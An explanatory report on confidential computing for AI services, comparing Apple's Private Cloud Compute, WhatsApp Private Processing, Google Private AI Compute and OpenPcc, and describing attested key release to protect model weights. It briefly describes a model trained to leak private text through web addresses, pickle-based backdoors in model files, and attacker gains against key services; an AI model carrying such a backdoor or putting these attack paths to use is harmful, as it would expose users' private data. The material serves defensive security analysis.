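Removing code also protects against bugs that nobody has found yet, as Anthropic argues in a study of 25 open-source projects reported in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. The developers' fix put about 20% of the code out of strangers' reach. An image without remote login doesn't need OpenSSH.

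Even so, a lot of code remains. The *OpenPcc* prototype runs Debian 13 with Linux kernel 6.12, NVIDIA's driver, CUDA 13.2, vLLM, and attestation software from Intel and NVIDIA. vLLM also needs Python and PyTorch, a large machine-learning library. The Linux source code alone has about 40 million lines. Most of them support hardware that a CVM does not have, so a purpose-built kernel can omit them, but the whole stack probably still contains several million lines. The 25 projects in Anthropic's study had just over five million lines in total, and Claude counted more than 17,000 configuration options in that code, 3,842 of them relevant to security. Gloria Z would prefer an image with no kernel, but the GPU driver needs one.

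### Binaries or source code

Apple publishes the binaries of every production release, but source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Researchers can start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, run demonstration models on it, and modify and debug it. Apple pays rewards for important findings. It argues that researchers already study iPhones in this way. Binaries are also what the server runs, so a researcher can match them to the log without rebuilding anything.

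Critics reply that a binary is much harder to understand than source code. Millet and Lauverjat, in *Apple Announcing Private Cloud Compute*, a commentary written soon after Apple's announcement, complain that closed source makes back doors and vulnerabilities harder to find. Their company, Mithril Security, sells a competing product with open source code, so they had a commercial reason to say this. But Trail of Bits, which praised Apple's design, also warned that researchers might need to do extensive reverse engineering, which could be "difficult, if not impossible" for Apple's custom machine-learning hardware.

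A flaw recently found in Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products, supports the critics. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers had a model review the code, and it found a mistake in the firmware update process that could let the chip run unverified firmware. A closed root of trust could contain the same mistake, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect. But AI is also getting better at analysing compiled programs, so the difference may shrink.

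For now, published binaries are enough to establish which program is running and to stop a company from secretly giving one user a different one. But finding out what the program does is slower and more expensive with only a binary than with source code that outsiders can rebuild. If they can't rebuild the source code, they still have to analyse the binary.

### Can the weights and serving code stay secret?

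A model's weights are easier to keep secret than its code. Gloria Z suggests thinking of the weights as numbers that the program multiplies with the user's input. On that view, hiding them does little harm to an audit of the program, because they cannot open a network connection or write a file by themselves.

This holds only if the program loads the weights purely as data and the surrounding code controls where the answers go. Some model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain executable code. Trail of Bits has used it to build attacks that install back doors or swap a model's weights during loading. If the model can browse the web, its developer could train it to put private text into a web address, and reviewing the serving code would not reveal the cause. Reviewers would need to check that the enclave blocks or restricts outgoing connections.

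The measurements should include a hash of the weights, so that the company cannot swap models unnoticed. An evaluator could then test a model, and users could confirm that they are talking to the same one, without either seeing the weights. But Gloria Z warns that a company might leave the order of the weights unspecified to hide the model's architecture, which could allow two very different models to share a hash.

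A cryptographic proof can show which model generated a reply without relying on an enclave. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a reply came from a model with a particular set of committed weights, without revealing the weights. Anthropic and its collaborators tested it on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes a client about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Producing proofs requires about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary serving. That is too much for every reply, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random, would add about 7%. FlashProve does not show that the operator kept the prompt private, so it can complement an enclave but not replace one.

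Secret serving code is a bigger problem because it handles the unencrypted prompt. A company could give the source to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and let the auditor publish the hash of the version it reviewed. Users would then have to trust the auditor, and every update would need a new review. The company could also run the secret part in a compartment with no network or disk access, and publish the code that enforces those limits. Reviewers could then concentrate on the published code. GPU kernels, where companies often keep their most valuable optimisations, seem well suited to this, although they run on GPUs whose firmware is closed.

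### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification replaces some of the reviewing with mathematical proof. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and then prove that the program satisfies it for every allowed input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Until recently this took experts years, even for small programs. AI can now write the proofs, and Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that mistakes in them do no harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again.

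The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in proofs that run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests can try only some inputs, while the proofs show that the test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for every input under 64 MB.

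According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. They apply to single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. An inference server runs many threads, usually on Intel or AMD processors, and passes most of its work to GPUs. The proofs also rule out only crashes, so a program that saved every prompt to disk could still satisfy the no-crash property.

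In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented proofs about the machine code of the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proofs show, among other things, that the initial key exchange stays secret and that someone who steals today's keys cannot decrypt earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which people have to trust or read. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the AI flagged about 1% of the code for human review. The programs that handle keys and attestation in a private AI service's CVM do similar work, so they would be a sensible next target.

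Any error in the specification carries over into the guarantee. Inc. Russia reports a warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, that developers who let AI write the specifications may feel safer than they are. It also quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws in the verified code in its own tests. FlashProve has a similar problem because its developers proved the protocol sound but do not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

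For a private AI service, the specification would need to include a property such as "the prompt leaves the enclave only in the encrypted reply to the user". Proving this for a whole inference server would require formal descriptions of both the processor and the GPU. Outsiders cannot describe the GPU accurately while so much of its firmware is closed.

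## Services that run AI this way today

Apple, Meta and Google all run AI features for ordinary users inside protected servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) was the first, and the others resemble it closely. An iPhone handles a request itself if its small model is good enough, and otherwise sends it to PCC. Apple announced PCC in June 2024 and released it that October (Mortensen, 2025, *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*). Mortensen's company, Confident Security, sells a similar service to businesses.

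### Apple's five requirements

Apple designed PCC around five requirements.

1. Stateless computation. A server may use a person's data only to answer that person's request, and it must keep nothing after replying, even in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees. Technical limits have to uphold the privacy promises, so PCC cannot depend on the good behaviour of outside parts such as the load balancer, which spreads requests across servers.
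3. No privileged runtime access. Apple's own staff must have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
4. Non-targetability. An attacker who wants one person's data must have to attack the whole system, which somebody would probably notice.
5. Verifiable transparency. Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers run the same version.

Mortensen's example of the second requirement is remote login, which Apple removed instead of merely forbidding.

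Non-targetability is the most unusual of Apple's five requirements. Apple wanted a compromised server to expose only the requests that happen to reach it. In an ordinary cloud service, every application server holds credentials for the whole database, so an attacker who takes over one server can look up any user's data.

### One request on Apple's own servers

Suppose the doctor asks an iPhone to summarise a long patient history. In the 2024 design, the request travels roughly like this.

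1. The phone obtains a single-use credential, which proves that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is.
2. It contacts PCC through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. The load balancer sees the credential and which model the phone needs, but not the prompt. It proposes a group of servers that are probably free.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its measurements with the public log.
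5. The phone encrypts the prompt, then encrypts the prompt's key separately for each server that passed.
6. One of these servers decrypts the prompt. Its private key never leaves the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips.
7. The server returns the answer and deletes the data. From time to time it also recycles the memory that handled requests, and each reboot replaces the key to its disk, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

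The credential relies on a blind signature, which lets Apple sign a number without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone picks a secret number m and a random number r. Apple has a public key (n, e) and a private key d. The phone sends Apple

H(m) × r^e mod n

Apple checks that the phone is entitled to use the service and raises this value to the power d, which gives

H(m)^d × r mod n

The phone divides by r to get H(m)^d, a valid signature on m. When the phone later uses the credential, Apple can verify the signature but cannot tell which phone requested it. Mortensen compares this to buying coins at an arcade, where the machines accept any valid coin but cannot identify the buyer.

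Apple calls its method of spreading requests across servers "target diffusion". Suppose an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers and phones encrypt each request for ten of them. The attacker could decrypt about 1% of requests but could not choose whose. Someone who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of having at least one exposed (1 − 0.99^100). The method is therefore much better at protecting a chosen target than at preventing a frequent user's requests from being exposed by chance.

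This depends on the load balancer choosing servers without an attacker's interference. Apple lets outsiders check those choices statistically, in case an attacker controls both the load balancer and a server. Trail of Bits replied that such an attacker could probably fake the statistics unless the auditors collected them from the network itself.

### How Apple vouches for its servers

A phone accepts only servers with a certificate from Apple. During manufacturing, Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution, seals the case and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer present.

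The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined how Apple issues certificates to its servers, in reports published by Apple (2025, 2026). The later report concludes that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. A single signing session may cover thousands of servers, and each server must pass five checks to get a certificate. Ernst & Young gave no opinion on the AI services themselves, so the audit supports the claim that the servers are genuine but not that their software keeps prompts private.

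Apple relies on outside researchers to find flaws in the software. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code of the attacker's choice with any permissions it wants, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported a $150,000 award for a flaw in the program that sets up PCC servers as they start. An attacker who controlled a server's configuration could have written files with full privileges and redirected the server's operational data to another machine. The researcher found the flaw with Apple's public research tools, which shows that the tools are good enough for serious security research. The flaw also shows that software can appear in the public log and pass attestation but still be vulnerable.

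Even with perfect software, users would have to trust Apple, which both runs the service and vouches for its hardware. Trail of Bits objected in 2024 that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, and *OpenPcc* makes the same criticism.

### The extension to Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would run on Google's servers as well as its own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the newest Apple models use technology from Google's Gemini family, and that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud.

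Ernst & Young's report shows that Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) was already using space in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC before its arrangement with Google. Those companies were responsible for physical security there. Apple nevertheless describes the Google arrangement as PCC's first use of third-party data centres. The larger change is that Google also supplies the servers and the cloud platform.

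The new version combines Intel TDX, NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing and Google's Titan, a security chip that serves as a root of trust for the host. NVIDIA confirms that the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. Apple added several protections that a standard confidential machine lacks.

An append-only ledger lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. A genuine chip that somebody bought elsewhere and tampered with would have a valid certificate from Intel or NVIDIA, but it would not be in the ledger. The ledger addresses the weakness that auditors found in WhatsApp's app, which accepted any AMD chip.

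Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that an attacker could use to leak data. An attacker who forged a quote with a stolen Intel signing key would still have to get past the other vendor's attestation. This addresses the complaint that Apple vouches for itself, although Apple's post does not list which components the rule covers.

The private keys that decrypt requests are in a separate CVM that receives no outside input. An attacker who took over the inference software with a malicious prompt might read other prompts on that server, but could not copy the keys and use them elsewhere. A dedicated process reads each request first, and PCC restarts the shared inference software often, which limits how long an intruder can stay.

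The most unusual part is that Apple includes the host's software in the TCB, which confidential computing normally excludes, because a hostile host could still spy on a CVM through side channels. The host's software must therefore meet the same rules on publication and staff access as the software in the CVM. This gives reviewers much more code to read, but Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for the purpose (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

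### What Apple has delivered

As of June, Apple planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, give more technical detail at the Confidential Computing Summit that month, and update its security guide later in the year.

Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a scale from Level 0, where users rely on a company's policies, to Level 3, which adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware. Apple wrote the scale and puts its own service at the top, but it is a useful reminder that a service that uses enclaves may still be able to single out a user.

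Some features went live before the summer preview ended. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) reported in early July that Apple's office apps on iOS 26, the released version, already asked permission to send data to Google Cloud to generate shapes. Some people's requests may therefore have reached Google's machines before all the protections were in place.

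Apple has also expanded the guide, but apparently not yet for Google Cloud. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured a new version dated 7 July. Its table of contents has no chapter on Google Cloud. It does list several additions that complicate the 2024 design:

- One agent can hold a conversation over several turns and keeps a limited amount of information between requests.
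- Another coordinates tools on several servers. The user's phone does not check all of these servers itself, because PCC servers can check one another on its behalf.
- Some features look up records outside the protected servers with a cryptographic method that hides which records they want.

It is unclear whether Apple has since published the missing chapter or finished phasing in the protections. Ernst & Young's 2026 report covers Apple's own chips and a period that ended before the announcement, so it is not evidence on either point.

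InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who sees the design as an engineering answer to a business problem, Apple's need for Google's models. Sandhu also asks what happens if a government orders Google to hand over data that Apple would have fought in court to protect. If the protections work, Google could hand over only ciphertext. But a government could also order Google to give it physical access to the servers, and Apple has less control over access in Google's buildings than in its own. According to InfoQ, Apple has not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asks how users can find out where a request went, which matters to businesses that must keep data in one country.

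### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 so that WhatsApp could offer AI features without giving Meta access to encrypted chats. The first features were summaries and writing suggestions. In May 2026, Meta extended it to Incognito Chat, in which people talk to Meta's assistant directly and the messages disappear by default (*Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, 2026).

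Meta's design closely follows Apple's but uses hardware that anyone can buy: AMD SEV-SNP for the confidential virtual machines, and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Fastly runs the relay that hides the user's IP address, and anonymous credentials hide the user's account. Cloudflare keeps the log. According to *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Meta acknowledges that neither the NVLink connections between its GPUs nor the GPUs' memory is encrypted yet.

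A second outside review, in addition to the Trail of Bits audit, is NCC Group's *WhatsApp message summarization report* (2025). It found no way in the source code to use messages for other purposes, and concluded that attacks on specific users are infeasible as long as Meta does not collude with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare. NCC Group also considers it critical that phones get the relay system's encryption keys from a third party. If Meta could give one person a unique key, every request encrypted with it would identify that person, even though the relay had hidden their address.

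Web searches are an exception to Incognito Chat's privacy because they leave the enclave and pass through Meta's systems to outside search companies. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) reports a limit of five searches per prompt and 100 characters per search, so up to 500 characters can leave the enclave this way for each prompt. Meta says it does not link the searches to the user, but a search that mentions a rare disease and a small town may still reveal who is asking.

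In September 2026 Meta extended the system to its AI glasses, which need to remember things over time. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how an enclave encrypts this information with a key from the user before Meta stores it. To search it later, the user's device sends the key to an enclave that has passed attestation. The search also runs inside an enclave, because an ordinary database would reveal when and how often somebody looked something up. A stolen key could do much more damage here than in the stateless design, because it could expose months of somebody's life instead of one short request.

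Many critics distrust Meta more than they distrust the technology. Five days before launching Incognito Chat, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. Meta said few people used it, and privacy advocates replied that Meta had hidden the setting and never made it the default. Attestation is meant for cases where users distrust the operator, but it cannot stop Meta from withdrawing Incognito Chat later.

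The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has a more basic objection, which is that AI features blur the line between a private conversation and a company's servers (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*). Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about features that run entirely on the phone. A person may also not want a friend to send their shared chat to an AI model. Meta partly addresses this by requiring the features to be optional and letting people block them in sensitive chats through a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy (*Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*, 2025).

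### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its larger Gemini models with privacy similar to processing data on the phone. eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* describes a system built on Google's TPUs and on protected hardware that Google calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. The user's device verifies the enclave through attestation and encrypts the user's data for it. According to *OpenPcc*, the CPU side uses AMD SEV-SNP.

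Outsiders can check much less of Google's system than of Apple's. Google has released a summary of an audit by NCC Group, but *OpenPcc* found neither binaries nor source code. *OpenPcc* also gives Google full credit for separating the company that runs the service from the one that vouches for the hardware, yet its text criticises Google for filling both roles. That criticism seems right for the TPUs, because Google designs and certifies them itself.

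Google helped to build an open-source host stack for Apple's service but has not opened its own as fully. Google also plans to add a memory on its servers that follows users from one device to another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). As with Meta's glasses, protecting stored data would then matter as much as protecting each request.

### Azure, Tinfoil and other services for businesses

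Businesses can buy similar protection, but they get less help checking it. Microsoft began work on private inference for Azure AI in September 2024, and it was still in private preview when Mortensen spoke in mid-2025. Azure also rents out confidential H100 machines, on which customers can run their own models. These customers control the software inside the CVM but depend on Microsoft for the early boot stages. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no cloud company let customers fully verify those stages.

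Startups have tried to offer something closer to PCC. Tinfoil runs openly available models on confidential NVIDIA GPUs. In 2025 it published the source code of its enclaves and had GitHub Actions build them, so customers could trace a measurement to readable code if they trusted GitHub's build service. Mortensen argues that any developer can now get most of the parts, including relays, anonymous credentials and public logs such as Sigsum and Rekor. Attestation is the hardest part to add because it differs between platforms.

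These companies have to bill customers, a problem Apple and Meta mostly avoid. If a customer has paid for 2,000 tokens, the company has to count them, but an anonymous request does not show which customer sent it. A business service may therefore hide the contents of prompts but still record how much each customer uses.

### The open design in *OpenPcc*

*OpenPcc* is a research prototype meant to give anyone the protections of PCC on hardware they can buy. Its inference server runs the model in a TDX machine with one H100. A gateway passes encrypted messages between users and servers but has no keys to decrypt them. The user's client software encrypts a prompt only after checking a composite attestation token from Intel and the token's link to the server's public key. After each request, the server erases the prompt and its KV cache before sending the reply.

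The design has a clear advantage over Apple's original one because Intel and NVIDIA, which do not run the service, vouch for the hardware. The prototype is less convincing. Its client accepts processors whose firmware Intel has marked as out of date, so it could let in chips with known flaws. The published description of its checks covers the firmware measurement but not the registers that record the kernel and the application. If the client checks only the firmware, an operator could change the application without being caught.

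*OpenPcc* rates its own system as fully providing all seven properties it compares, including anonymity. But the anonymity would come from an outside relay, and the paper mentions no relay in its experiments, which ran the client, gateway and inference server on a single machine. *OpenPcc* is better seen as evidence that the parts work together with modest overhead than as a service ready for the public.

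### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer a service like PCC as of early December 2026, although both have shown interest. OpenAI's interest came partly from a lawsuit in which a court ordered it in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI later reported that it no longer had to keep new logs after 26 September 2025, but a court also ordered it to hand over 20 million chats as evidence. OpenAI responded that its long-term plans include encrypting messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI cannot read them. The model would still need the unencrypted text, so this would presumably require an enclave.

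The white paper Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in 2025 outlines how such a system could work but does not announce a product. InfoQ reports that Amazon's Bedrock service, which previously kept no record of customers' prompts, has moved away from this kind of privacy by requiring 30 days' retention for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

An agreement to keep no data also gives weaker protection than an enclave. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ distinguishes "zero data retention", in which the company keeps no logs, from "zero operator access", in which its staff cannot see the data at any point. With zero data retention, the company's servers still handle readable prompts, and the customer must trust that nobody saves them.

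### Stopping abuse without reading the chats

AI companies normally search conversations for fraud, threats and attempts to build weapons. Enclaves hinder these searches, and services handle the problem in different ways.

Apple mainly limits who can send requests, using credentials that let it turn away devices that behave suspiciously without connecting a person to a prompt. When a device obtains a credential, Apple's fraud checks pass along eight bits of information, whose meaning Apple had not disclosed by late 2025. If 100 million users were spread evenly across the 256 possible values, each value would cover about 390,000 people, far too many to identify anyone. A value that Apple gave to very few people would reveal more, but only the protected servers process this information.

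Meta adds a second model, also running in an enclave, that checks the answers and blocks those that break Meta's rules. Nobody at Meta has to see the conversation. But the model can judge only the text it is given, so it would probably miss someone who spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

OpenAI has described a third approach for its future system, in which automated software looks for problems and passes only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. This would catch more, but some conversations would leave the enclave in readable form. The company could also widen the criteria later, perhaps under pressure from a government. Attestation could limit this risk if the measurements covered the detection software and its rules, because every change would then appear in the public log. The log would not show how often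 conversations were sent to reviewers, which users would still need to know.

Removing the records also has a disadvantage for users. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that people should be able to ask an AI personal questions privately, but that they are trusting it not to mislead them. Tech Times points out that if Incognito Chat gives someone dangerous medical advice, there is no log to support a complaint. Users could keep their own copy, but this is unlikely because messages disappear by default.

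### How many people use them

There is little public evidence of how many people use these services. WhatsApp has more than two billion users, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* (2026), but that is only the number who might eventually get Incognito Chat. Ernst & Young refers to signing sessions for thousands of servers, which suggests that PCC is large, but it gives no number of users or requests. The number of people who use Apple's AI features would overstate PCC's use, because requests that Apple devices send to ChatGPT do not go through PCC.

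### How the services compare

| | PCC on Apple chips | PCC on Google Cloud | WhatsApp Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute | *OpenPcc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple silicon | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | AMD SEV-SNP, Google TPUs | Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100 |
| Who controls the software | Apple | Apple; Google helped build the host stack | Meta | Google | Whoever deploys it |
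| Public material | All production binaries, some source code, research tools | Open-source host stack; Apple has promised binaries and tools | White paper, log of hashes, audit reports | Audit summary, but no binaries or source code | Source code |
| Can outsiders rebuild it? | No | Not shown | No | No | Yes, according to the paper |
| How it hides the user's identity | Outside relay, single-use credentials | The same | Outside relay, anonymous credentials | *OpenPcc* gives it full credit | Outside relay, but only in the design |
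| Independent audits | Ernst & Young, on how servers join the fleet | None known | Trail of Bits, NCC Group | NCC Group | None known |
| Exceptions | Fraud signal; some agents keep limited information | Some features ask permission first | Web searches leave the enclave; a model checks answers | Planned memory across devices | No abuse monitoring described |

None of these services is fully verifiable. PCC on Google Cloud has the best design for checking that the hardware is genuine, with two independent vendors and a ledger of machines, provided that Apple has fully implemented it. WhatsApp's users can rely on AMD and NVIDIA for this check, but they have to trust Meta about the physical condition of the chips. Only Apple and its auditor vouch for Apple's own chips, and Google is in a similar position with its TPUs. *OpenPcc* relies on Intel and NVIDIA but weakens the check by accepting outdated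 firmware.

Apple gives the strongest assurance that its servers run the software it has published, because phones reject any server whose software is missing from its log of releases, and researchers can download the binaries. WhatsApp's app also checks a log, but outsiders cannot rebuild the software behind the hashes. Google has not published its service's software, so outsiders have nothing to compare. *OpenPcc* publishes everything, though its client may not check enough of it. Tinfoil's customers can compare the running software with the published version using GitHub's signature, while customers who rent machines from Azure can do so only for the parts they install themselves.

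Confidence that the software works as promised depends on how closely people have examined it. Meta gave two security companies access to its source code, and the Trail of Bits audit found serious flaws that Meta then mostly fixed. Apple lets far more people inspect its software, but mostly as binaries, and the flaw that Sentry reported suggests that there may be others. Google's users have only an auditor's summary. Anyone can read the code of *OpenPcc* or Tinfoil, but that does not guarantee that somebody competent has studied it.

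No service shows that no other programs are running. PCC on Google Cloud comes closest because it attests the host as well as the CVM, which would make it harder to hide a second, unlisted program on the same machine. But Apple's ledger covers only Apple's own fleet, not the rest of Google's data centre.

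## Keeping model weights from the operator

Enclaves can hide a model from the operator, as well as the patient records it reads. Developers want this because their models often run on machines that belong to someone else. Many developers rent servers from cloud companies, and some banks, hospitals and governments want the model in their own data centre so that their records stay on site. NVIDIA, which publishes a reference design for such installations, says they also give heavy users more predictable costs than paying per request. Without an enclave, the developer would give these customers a copy of its model.

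### Why a theft is permanent

A developer can block someone who abuses its online service, but not someone who has the weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training costs far more, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

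The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. To undo the theft, the developer would have to find and delete every copy. By mid-2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

### How the key reaches the enclave

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the operator receives the weights only as ciphertext. The ciphertext can sit in ordinary cloud storage, so the main task is to protect the key. A key service holds keys and releases them under a fixed policy. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then has the key service encrypt the data key with a master key:

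stored weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)

wrapped key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

Attested key release means that the service unwraps the data key only for an enclave that has proved what it is running.

1. The parties agree on an enclave image, and the developer enters its measurements in the key service's policy.
2. The operator starts the image and copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped key.
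3. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation report that includes the public key.
4. It sends the report and the wrapped key to the key service over an encrypted connection, which the operator's software relays but cannot read.
5. The key service checks the report, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

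NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes much the same sequence for a customer's own servers. The verifier also supplies a nonce and rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and unapproved GPU states.

The image must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because the operator can examine its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a generic program that can load many different models. This program rarely needs to change, so reviewers have fewer versions to check.

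Containers complicate the key-release policy. In Confidential AI's system, according to its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, launch measurements cover the whole machine but not the containers that start on it later. Two containers on one machine would present the same report, so either could obtain a key meant for the other. The company had to give each workload its own identity, and its key service now refuses a container with a different image or with the approved image but different start-up arguments.

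### Where to keep the key

A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, because it may already be able to check that company's enclaves. But the cloud company or an intruder could bypass the policy that controls who can use the keys. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights, adds themselves to the policy and decrypts everything, which could happen even if the enclave works perfectly.

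Running the key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to secure the connection and write its own attestation checks, which are easy to get wrong. The strictest option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. This is difficult because some CVMs have no persistent storage and lose their memory contents when they stop.

For installations at a customer's site, NVIDIA's sequence has the developer load the key and the policy into a key service on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the guarantee fails if anyone other than the developer controls the key service and only software enforces its policy. Fortanix (2026), which sells this part of the system, keeps the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to resist tampering. It also offers a version for air-gapped sites, which have no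 connection to outside networks. The developer then depends on that device and on whoever can change its policy. If someone later finds a flaw in an approved image, the developer presumably can't withdraw its approval from an air-gapped site without the customer's cooperation.

### What an attacker gains at each step

| What fails | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Storage of the encrypted weights | Ciphertext to keep until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher |
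| Control over the key service's policy | The ability to decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave |
| Removal of old approvals | The chance to start a retired image with a known flaw, let it obtain the key, then exploit the flaw |
| The key service's attestation check | The key, for a malicious program or an enclave in debug mode |
| The enclave's connection to the key service | The chance to intercept or alter the exchange |
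| The enclave's code | Possibly control of a program that has the decrypted weights |
| The GPU's protective settings | Possible access to the weights in GPU memory |
| The build system | Malicious code inside an image that the parties then approve |
| The keys that sign attestation reports | Forged reports for any program |

Several of these failures involve ordinary servers and administrators' accounts, which are probably easier to attack than a processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they suggest disconnecting the service except when an enclave needs the key. They also advise against using one key for many models, partly because weights are so large that they could exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt with one key.

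Controlling the build matters as much as controlling the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the developer and the operator to share or publish the enclave's source code and check the image with a reproducible build. Failing that, they suggest tools that compare a binary with its source. The build tools also need protection. A 2016 security talk they cite showed that one set of enclave tools was downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

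### RAND's two highest levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. Security level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written with security staff from AI companies, compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

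RAND includes confidential computing in SL4 "when available", and SL5 includes every SL4 measure. RAND sets three conditions, and the hardware on sale in 2026 only partly meets them.

The TEE must resist physical attacks. RAND found in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* still lists physical attacks and side channels among the threats its design does not protect against. Thiergart and colleagues identify the same gap and also object that Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code. Vera Rubin's encryption of the links across a rack would help against cable tapping, but it does not stop someone from tampering with a chip.

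RAND also requires the key that encrypts the weights to be created and stored only inside the TEE. Current CVMs can create keys, but attested key release usually brings the key in from outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's condition as effectively requiring a key service inside the enclave, the hardest of their three options to build.

The last condition is that the TEE run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Developers can meet this condition today for the software in the CVM, but not fully for the GPU, because its firmware is closed.

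Thiergart and colleagues also describe what they call a composition attack, in which an attacker combines individually permitted operations to leak data. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, attests the sequence of tasks as well as the tasks themselves. Developers could instead merge many operations into a few larger GPU programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This would not need the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complex.

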